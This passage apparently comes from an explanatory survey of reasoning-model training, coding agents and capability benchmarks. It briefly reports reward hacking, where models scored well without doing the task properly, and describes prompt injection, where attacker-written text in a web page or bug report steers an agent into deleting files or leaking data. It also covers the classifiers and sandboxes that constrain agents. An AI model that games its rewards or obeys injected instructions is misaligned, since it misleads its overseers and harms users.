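Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other twelve are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, again with a penalty for changing the model too much at once. If all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

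R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The first version of DeepSeek's paper gave 71.0% for single attempts, and other sources repeat that figure, including *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). As training went on, the model wrote increasingly long answers, up to thousands of tokens, in which it checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step. Its post-training included no examples of this behaviour, though the pretraining text may well have contained some.

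DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for these problems because, in long training runs, its models found ways to score well without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and general questions. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, more fine-tuning and some training on preferences. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking.

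### New abilities or more reliable ones

OpenAI had described training on human preferences as unlocking what GPT-3 could already do. Researchers disagree about whether the same is true of training on checkable answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. An invented example with two problems shows how it can separate reliability from range:

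| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After reinforcement learning | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B at all.

Yue and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when given only a few attempts at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models (the same models before that training) caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could.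 The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

A base model might also reach the right answer by luck, especially on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also argued mathematically that if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, rewarding right answers will on average make correct reasoning more common, even though no program checks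 the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves. Among the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, they found correct reasoning for five out of six. This sample is too small to rule out Wen's explanation. Wen's group checked far more solutions, but relied on an 8-billion-parameter model to judge most of them. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. But the evidence on programming conflicts, since Wen and colleagues cite another study in which the trained model kept its lead on recent problems.

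Experiments in 2026 showed more clearly what training changes in the model. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write answers but substituted the trained model's token wherever their top choices differed, about 4% of the time. The base model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps but often chose the wrong direction. The substituted tokens had large effects because each one influenced everything that followed, and the answers became almost twice as long.

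In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods they taught a small model. They invented an arithmetic in which symbols stood for numbers, and trained versions of the model to solve problems by working forwards, backwards or either way. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version trained on both methods learned which to use and got at least 95% right. Versions trained on only one stayed at about 50% to 60%, and none learned the other method. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a model solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. It also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning.

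Other experiments suggest that a model can get beyond its starting point by combining steps it already knows, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes models trained on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way scored 69% on chains of three problems, which were absent from its training, against 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The argument is plausible because the chances of success multiply across steps. If accuracy per step rises from 70% to 95%, a model that completed a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 attempts will complete it about once in five. It makes little difference to users whether this is called a new ability or greater reliability, because they could not have paid for 44,000 attempts.

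Reinforcement learning still needs the model to succeed occasionally. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, and had a stronger model write solutions to a few of them. They fine-tuned the weaker model on these solutions before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. The share of test problems it could solve within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Yue and colleagues also found that training on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems a model could solve. A developer that already has the strongest model can't use this method, and must get the first success from people, easier versions of the problem or many more attempts.

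These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training runs, so they can't establish a limit for the largest models. By late 2026, the largest models were solving problems that no person had solved. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presents its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The models could not have copied these proofs from their pretraining text, so the results rule out the pessimistic reading of Yue's experiment, that models trained with reinforcement learning can only repeat solutions people have already found. Measuring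 how much reinforcement learning contributed would require giving the same models many attempts at the same problems before that training.

### Why mathematics and code gained most

Reinforcement learning requires judging many answers. Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps used 512 answers, more than 5 million in all. A program can check that many numerical answers against the correct ones with very little computation, and can run tests on code nearly as easily. People would take far longer and would disagree with each other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason this kind of training became central to reasoning models.

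OpenAI's scores for GPT-4o and o1, with one attempt per question, show how uneven the gains were:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| Advanced physics (GPQA) | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Advanced chemistry (GPQA) | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Advanced biology (GPQA) | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| Academic and professional knowledge (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

In programming contests, o1 ranked above 89% of human competitors and GPT-4o above 11%. The gain on MMLU was small partly because GPT-4o already scored high, but biology improved less than physics despite having as much room for improvement. Physics questions probably depend more on long calculations, and biology questions on knowing facts, which extra reasoning can't supply. When people compared answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, data analysis and programming,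 but not for some writing tasks.

An essay or a business plan has no answer key, and *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes training on checkable answers as fundamentally limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming. Any forecast based on the gains from this training depends on whether they extend to other work. Even in mathematics, a program that checks only the final number will reward a lucky guess, and incorrect code can pass weak tests. But a model that can run tests while it programs can find its mistakes in time to correct them, and coding agents depend on this.

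## From completing code to coding agents

OpenAI's Codex model of 2021 wrote code but had no way to run it. GitHub Copilot suggested code inside an editor. It sent a model the lines around the cursor and showed the model's continuation, which the programmer accepted or rejected. A coding agent, such as Claude Code from 2025, does a whole task. It reads files, edits them and runs tests, and it uses the result of each action to choose the next. OpenAI reused the name Codex for its own agent in 2025.

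### Codex and HumanEval

Code suits next-token prediction because it is repetitive. According to the University of Virginia lecture notes *Historical Foundations*, Abram Hindle and colleagues found in 2012 that models based on counts of short sequences predicted Java and C programs better than English prose. GPT-3 could write simple programs, although OpenAI had not trained it for that purpose.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The largest resulting model, Codex, had 12 billion parameters. Starting from a GPT model made training faster, but to the researchers' surprise, the finished model was no better than one trained from scratch, possibly because there was so much code to learn from.

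Earlier tests of code-writing models had mostly compared the text of the model's program with a reference solution, as BLEU does for translations. But a small difference in text can change what a program does, and the same task can be solved with very different code. The researchers therefore wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether the code works. The problems had to be new because the training data already contained solutions to most published ones.

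Codex had a 90% chance of correctly writing a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and a 17% chance for one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions. The chance was only 0.5% for a function that undoes a simple code, which rotates a text's letters in groups of three.

HumanEval scores are usually given as pass@k, the measure of success within k attempts that Yue and colleagues later used. Making exactly k attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed the tests, and calculated

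pass@k = average over problems of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n are all wrong. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem and 2 of them pass. There are 120 ways to choose 3 of the 10, and 56 of these leave out both correct programs, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. A tempting shortcut treats the observed 20% as the true success rate and gives 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. On average this shortcut gives too low a result.

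Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and about 70% with 100 (the paper gives both 70.2% and 72.3%). GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex trained further on correct, self-contained functions solved 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. When the researchers chose one of that version's 100 programs by highest average log-probability per token, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of the benefit of extra attempts therefore depended on running the programs against the tests.

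Codex also did badly when a description contained several operations. The researchers built problems by chaining simple steps, such as converting text to lower case, then removing every third character. Each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, whereas a person who can program two such steps can normally program ten.

### Copilot's first design

GitHub Copilot was a product built on a version of Codex. GitHub (2021) introduced it that June as a tool that suggests "whole lines or entire functions" while a programmer types. In an example on GitHub's preview page, the programmer has written the first line of a function and a comment saying that the function should use a web service to determine whether a text is positive. Copilot fills in the web request and the line that returns the answer.

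Ordinary software assembled the prompt. The first version used only the text before the cursor in the file the programmer was editing (GitHub, 2023). Two years later, models that were fast enough for the job could still process only about 6,000 characters, perhaps 150 lines of code, so choosing the right text mattered a great deal. Programmers accepted 5% more suggestions when GitHub added similar passages from other files open in the editor, and including even a poor match worked better than including none.

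Including the code after the cursor added a further 10%. The prompt marked which code came before the gap and which came after, and the model filled in the middle. This let a next-token model use the text on both sides, as BERT had done.

After these changes, programmers still had to test and correct the model's suggestions. If a suggestion called a function that did not exist, the programmer found out by running the program, then read the error message and fixed the code. An agent does these steps itself.

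### Models that act

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent in his review of 2025 as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (Willison, 2025). A tool is a function that the model can request, such as reading a file or running a command. The loop alternates between calling the model and carrying out its request. The harness is the ordinary software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and selects the text that goes into the prompt. Willison first encountered this pattern in early 2023 in ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, which let the model run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage.

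Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had already combined such actions with written reasoning. At step t the agent has a context, the record of everything it has observed and done so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here o stands for an observation and a for an action, and the model chooses the next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ). ReAct adds a kind of action called a thought, which is text that changes nothing outside the model but joins the context and so influences later actions. To answer a question using Wikipedia, the model might write that it needs to find a film's director, search for the film, receive the first sentences of the article, and write down what to look for next.

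The researchers tested Google's PaLM on answering questions that draw on several articles (HotpotQA) and judging factual claims (FEVER). The prompts contained three to six worked examples.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning and actions (ReAct) | 27.4% | 60.9% |

ReAct beat actions alone on both tests, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than answering immediately. The researchers read a sample of the wrong answers and found that invented facts explained 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. With ReAct, however, the model often repeated the same thoughts and searches without making progress.

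*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's gains on tasks that require a sequence of decisions. In its experiments, the improvement came from prompt examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts and actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. The criticism concerns prompting, and agents soon came to rely more on training. Yao and colleagues had found early evidence for that approach. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful runs, a ReAct model with 8 billion parameters did better on HotpotQA than a 62-billion-parameter model with any of the four kinds of prompt.

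In a modern agent, the prompt includes a structured definition of every tool, with its name, purpose and the information it needs. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) prints some of the definitions for OpenAI's agent. Its shell tool, which runs typed commands, takes a command, a folder in which to run it and a time limit. To read a file called README.md, the model writes the tool's name, the command "cat README.md" and the folder. The model only produces tokens, so the harness has to recognise them as a request, run the command and add the output to the prompt.

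### A bug fix, step by step

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" through Claude Code. Suppose this file checks whether a user's login has expired, and the tests fail because it compares a time in seconds with one in milliseconds.

| Turn | New text in the prompt | What the model writes | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General instructions, tool definitions, notes on the project and the user's request | A request to run the tests with `npm test` | Runs the command and captures the output, which lists three failures |
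| 2 | The three failures | Requests to read `auth.ts` and the file containing its tests | Reads both files |
| 3 | The contents of both files | A request to replace the faulty line, and another to run the tests again | Changes the file and runs the tests, which now pass |
| 4 | Confirmation of the change and the new test results | A sentence reporting the fix, with no tool request | Shows the sentence to the user and ends the loop |

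The harness has no rule for looking in the test file or running the tests twice. The model chose those actions based on the text in its prompt. If the tests had failed again in the third turn, the harness would have added the failures to the prompt and the loop would have continued. When a request is refused, the harness likewise adds the refusal to the prompt, and the model usually tries something else.

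The model keeps nothing between turns, so the harness sends the whole history every time. If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the harness sends 2.95 million tokens over 50 turns, of which only 108,000 are new. Caching avoids most of the repeated calculation by reusing the decoder's stored results for earlier tokens.

Caching works only if the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one. An early version of OpenAI's agent sometimes listed its tools in a different order, so the model had to process everything again. To keep the old prompt intact when the user changes folders during a session, the harness adds a message about the change instead of editing the original description.

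Willison writes in *How coding agents work* that a basic loop of this kind takes only "a few dozen lines of code", though a good one takes far more work.

### SWE-agent and interfaces designed for models

By 2024 the best method solved 94.4% of HumanEval, but writing one short function is much easier than finding and fixing a bug in a large project. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a better interface would help a model fix such bugs. It gave GPT-4 Turbo three ways to work on 300 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports.

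| System | Problems solved | Average cost of a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| A search program picks files and the model writes a fix in one go | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| An agent with an ordinary Linux shell | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| An agent with the SWE-agent interface | 18.0% | $1.67 |

An ordinary shell has no convenient command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file. The model had to rewrite the whole file or use an awkward search-and-replace command, and a successful change often produced no output to confirm it. SWE-agent added simple commands for searching, opening and editing. Opening a file displayed up to 100 numbered lines, and editing replaced a range of them and showed the result. A checker rejected any edit that introduced a serious syntax error and prompted the model to try again.

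Removing the editing command lowered the score from 18.0% to 10.3%, and removing the checker lowered it to 15.0%. The agent scored 12.7% when shown the whole file and 14.3% when shown only 30 lines. With a search tool that showed one match at a time, as code editors made for people do, it scored 12.0%, less than the 15.7% it scored with no special search tool, because the model stepped through every match and used up its budget. Some of these differences are small, since three percentage points on a 300-problem test is nine problems.

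The paper's summary reports a 10.7-point advantage over a shell agent that had no worked example in its prompt and solved 7.3%. The shell agent in the table, which solved 11.0%, is the fairer comparison because it had an example, as SWE-agent did.

### Outside tools, long histories and subagents

Programmers also want agents to use databases, web browsers and their company's own systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, is a common format for connecting agents to these services. The owner of a service runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the harness a list of tools with their names, descriptions and arguments. The harness passes these definitions to the model and forwards the model's requests to the server. Connecting 5 harnesses to 20 services could take 100 separate adapters without a common format, but takes only 25 implementations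 of MCP, one for each harness and each service.

The model uses an MCP tool just as it uses a built-in one. In Bolin's example, the list of tools includes a weather service beside the shell, and the service takes latitude and longitude as arguments. The definitions of many tools can fill much of the prompt, so Claude Code at first includes only the tools' names and loads a full definition when the model needs it. Some protections also don't cover outside tools. For example, OpenAI's harness confines its own shell to a sandbox but leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits.

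Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including those it writes. GPT-4 Turbo's window held 128,000 tokens. An agent that makes hundreds of tool requests can fill its window, mostly with old file listings and test results. SWE-agent kept the model's thoughts and actions but reduced all but the last five tool results to a single line each. Keeping the full history lowered its score by three points.

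When the history approaches the limit, current harnesses replace it with a summary, a process called compaction. The summary can omit something that later matters. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear, and advises users to put permanent rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. OpenAI's agent originally had the model write a summary. It now uses a service that returns a shorter history, part of it encrypted so that only OpenAI's servers can read it. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, announced in March 2026 that it had included summarising in the training of its own model, Composer, so that the model could learn from tasks longer than its context window.

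An agent can also save space by delegating work to a subagent, which is a separate run of the loop with its own context window. The main agent might assign one to find every place where a program checks passwords. The subagent could read 50 files and return a single paragraph, and the contents of the files would never enter the main agent's prompt. The main agent then depends on that paragraph being right. Anthropic also describes experimental agent teams, in which several agents share a task list and exchange messages directly.

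### Permission to act

An agent that can run tests in a shell can also use it to delete files or send private data to a stranger. The risk is greater when the agent reads a web page or bug report, which may contain instructions written by an attacker. In 2025 most coding agents asked the user to confirm almost every action. Willison regularly turned these prompts off despite knowing the risk, and found that the agent then felt like a different product. He cited security researcher Johann Rehberger's warning that people come to see a dangerous practice as normal when they repeatedly get away with it.

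By late November 2026, Claude Code no longer asked about each action by default. In its automatic mode, a classifier reviews most of the model's requests and blocks those it judges risky. Users can still choose to approve every edit and command, or have the agent write a plan without changing any source files. OpenAI's agent relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI, the computer's operating system enforces this sandbox, which typically restricts the agent to the current project and cuts off its network access by default. The agent asks for approval when it needs to go beyond these limits, and users can let a second agent answer for them.

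Claude Code and Cursor also save copies of files before changing them, so users can reverse a bad edit. The copies can't undo actions on other computers, such as deleting records from a company's live database.

### Three designs

The makers' documents from 2026 describe three products with the same basic loop.

| | Claude Code | Codex agent | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people use it | Terminal, editors, desktop app, web and Slack | Terminal, an editor extension and remote computers | Its own editor, terminal and web |
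| Models | Anthropic's | OpenAI's by default, or others through a compatible connection | Several companies' models and its own |
| Main protection | Automatic review of actions | Sandbox and requests for approval | Sandbox and saved copies of files |

Anthropic and OpenAI each build a harness alongside the models that run in it. Cursor supports models from rival companies, so it has to adjust its harness's instructions and tools for each model. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that Cursor's engineers spend weeks on these adjustments when they get early access to a new model.

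The agents also differ in how they find code. Claude Code's built-in tools search for file names and exact patterns of text, and OpenAI's agent can do the same with shell commands. Cursor has also offered search by meaning, which could connect a question about logging in with a function named "verify_credentials". In November 2025 Cursor reported that adding this search made its agent 12.5% more accurate.

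Coding agents have been growing more alike in how they handle larger jobs. Claude Code can start subagents, and Cursor has a coordinator that plans a project and assigns the parts to other agents. Engineers have used such agents to rewrite programs with hundreds of thousands of lines.

### Why small errors matter, and why agents survive them

If an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of success is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%. Reducing the error rate tenfold also lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to one half after 69 steps, and with a 0.1% error rate, after 693.

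This calculation fits Codex in 2021 fairly well, because Codex wrote a function in one go and lost at least half its success rate with each added operation. The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent, because many wrong steps do no lasting harm. Opening the wrong file wastes a little time, and a typing error makes a test fail, after which the agent can correct the error.

Suppose 1% of steps contain an error, tests expose 90% of those errors, and the agent repairs 90% of the exposed ones. The agent then repairs 81% of all its errors, so 0.19% of steps contain an error that remains. The chance of finishing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to 83%, although the model makes as many mistakes as before.

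The size of this benefit depends on how well the model uses feedback. According to the University of Virginia's notes, when researchers first gave models the error messages from their failed programs, the improvement was smaller than they had hoped. In SWE-agent's records from 2024, at least one edit failed in 52% of the runs with GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. A series of failed edits was the main problem in 23% of the unsuccessful runs that were classified.

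About half of those unsuccessful runs ended with a fix that was wrong or too narrow. A syntax checker cannot detect such errors, and the project's existing tests may miss them too. Agents recover best when a reliable check shows that they have failed. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) compares agents to brute-force search and advises programmers to give an agent a clear goal and tools for trying one solution after another.

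### How much came from the harness

The SWE-agent experiment also varied the model while keeping the harness fixed. On the same 300 problems, the results were:

| | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with files chosen by a search program | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | 13.0% |

The agent harness added 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 9 for Claude 3 Opus, while switching between the two models made a difference of at most 5. In early 2024, changing the harness mattered more than choosing between two of the best models. But both models were from the same generation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much years of progress in models contributed. The harness also needed a capable model. Yang and colleagues found that Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder performed poorly as agents, and Llama 3's context window of only 8,000 tokens left little room for a history of actions.

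The table also shows that the gain from a harness depends on the model, so no single percentage can describe how much of the improvement came from each. Claude 3 Opus did better than GPT-4 Turbo without the agent harness and worse with it. Yang and colleagues developed their interface using GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given that model an advantage.

The best-known account of the later improvement, Willison's (2026) *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, attributes most of it to the models. Willison dates a turning point to November 2025, when coding agents went from "often-work to mostly-work" and programmers could use them every day without spending most of their time correcting silly mistakes. He attributes the change to reinforcement learning on code with checkable results, which OpenAI and Anthropic had pursued for most of 2025, and notes that it worked especially well with the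 companies' own harnesses. He thinks reasoning had proved most useful for operating tools, because a reasoning model can plan several steps, examine the results and change the plan.

This is one programmer's judgement from experience, and he did not test new models in old harnesses. The timing partly supports him. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, so the loop was not new in November, though Anthropic had kept improving the software around it. Steady progress could also have felt sudden, for the same reason that all-or-nothing test scores jump. If the share of steps without a lasting error rises from 98.5% to 99.5%, an agent's success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 47% to 78%. Delegating starts to save time only at the higher rate, because at 47% a user has to check the work and often redo it.

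Training has since made it harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Cursor trained Composer to use the tools in its harness, which required running hundreds of thousands of sandboxed programming environments at once. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the company built Composer 2.5 by training the published parameters of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, further on code and then applying reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the harness. Replacing either the model or the harness would leave a model working with tools it wasn't trained to use. A full comparison would test old and new models in both old and new harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same spending limit. Without one, an agent's score can be attributed only to the combination of model and harness.

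## Measuring capability across models that differ this much

A comparison of old and new models in the same harness can't go back very far. BERT can't write a program or call a tool, so it can't attempt the tasks that test a coding agent. GLUE, the usual test in 2018, can't rank the newest models because nearly all of them would score too close to the maximum.

Even when two models take the same test, they may take it in different ways. On SuperGLUE, for example, GPT-3 scored only slightly higher than BERT's 69.0, but it worked from a few dozen examples in its prompt, while BERT needed fine-tuning. Researchers have dealt with these problems by replacing tests that stopped distinguishing between models and, more recently, by trying to place different tests on one scale.

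### From GLUE to MMLU

| Benchmark | Released | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 68.9 | 88.5 (July 2019) | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 69.0 | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 90.8% (September 2024) | 4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 81% (February 2026) | 18 months |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | October 2026 | 49.1% | In use | |

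People averaged 87.1 on GLUE, and RoBERTa passed that level in July 2019. GLUE's successor, SuperGLUE, had already come out by then. It kept two of the hardest GLUE tasks and added six others. People averaged 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and Microsoft's DeBERTa, another fine-tuned encoder, reached 90.3 in January 2021.

MMLU lasted longer, partly because models started with low scores. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and GPT-3 scored less than 20 points higher. By 2024 o1 had reached about the level that the MMLU paper estimated for experts in each subject.

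MMLU has some 14,000 questions, enough that luck hardly affects a model's score. Errors in the questions are a bigger problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of them contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or two correct options. If one model scores 91% and another 93%, the second may know more, or it may only match the key's wrong answers more often.

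### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues released in October 2023, takes its tasks from real software. The researchers collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a bug report or feature request and came with suitable tests.

The model receives the report and the project's code as it stood before the programmer's fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. A program then runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the model has solved the problem. The second set passed both before and after, and checks that the model has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes, and the score is the share of tasks solved. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, solved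 2%.

Many of the tasks were unfair, because some reports were too vague to act on and some tests required details missing from the report, such as the exact wording of an error message. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and used their judgements to select 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of these in August 2024, and by early 2026 the best models solved about 81%.

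*SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59% of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory, so they had evidently seen these tasks in training.

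The faulty tasks OpenAI found make up about 16% of the 500. If models could pass them only by luck or from memory, one that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best scores were already close to that, so a further gain of a few points might reflect better memory rather than better programming.

### Saturation, leaked questions and faulty grading

SWE-bench Verified had three defects at once: saturation, leaked tasks and faulty grading. Each needs a different remedy. Even a perfectly made test can become saturated, and the remedy is harder tasks. A leak puts questions or answers into a model's training data, which can raise its score on a test that would otherwise still be hard. Private or newly written tasks help with this. Faulty grading marks correct work as wrong or wrong work as correct, and someone has to check the tests to find these errors.

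The defects are easy to confuse because they can affect scores in similar ways. When scores level off at 81%, the models may have stopped improving, or the remaining tasks may be impossible to pass fairly. A forecaster who assumed the first explanation when the second was true would infer a slowdown that had not happened.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026), a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades a model's change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it, because maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published in November. That score is hard to compare with an 81% on SWE-bench Verified because the two benchmarks measure different things.

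### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model took both of their tests. Epoch AI does this for many models and benchmarks together in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method fits a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

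The function σ is the one in the loss for InstructGPT's reward model, and its value always lies between 0 and 1. The number α_b describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In this invented example, α is 1 for both tests:

| Model | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test | Fitted capability |
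|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | Not tested | 1 |
| Middle | 95% | 27% | 3 |
| New | Not tested | 73% | 5 |

The old model scored 73% on the easy test and the new model scored 73% on the hard one, so those two results alone are not enough to rank them. The middle model links them because it took both tests. By the formula, its 95% on the easy test puts it 3 units above that test's difficulty, and its 27% on the hard test puts it 1 unit below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 4 units harder, and since the old and new models got the same score on their respective tests, the new model is 4 units more capable.

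The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every C and D would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that combining so many tests makes the resulting number harder to interpret. The difference between 150 and 174 does not correspond to any particular piece of work. A single number also hides differences between skills, since a model strong in mathematics and weak in law can have the same index as one with the opposite strengths.

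The method also depends on the benchmarks that link the models. A benchmark on which every model scores near zero or near 100% gives almost no information about the distances between them. In principle, a chain of benchmarks could extend back to BERT, but it would have to cover the years when some models were fine-tuned for a test and others were only prompted, and the formula treats both kinds of score alike.

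### How METR calculates a time horizon

In March 2025 METR proposed a scale based on the time a skilled person needs for a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in that time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person anywhere from seconds to more than 20 hours. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the model, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.

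The next step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% for short tasks to near zero for long ones. Written in doublings of task length, the predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

p(t) = σ(b · log₂(h / t))

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is 0.5. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling, the curve gives:

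| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The log-odds are zero at the 50% horizon, and each halving of the task's length adds 0.7, so reaching 1.39 takes almost exactly two halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore about a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

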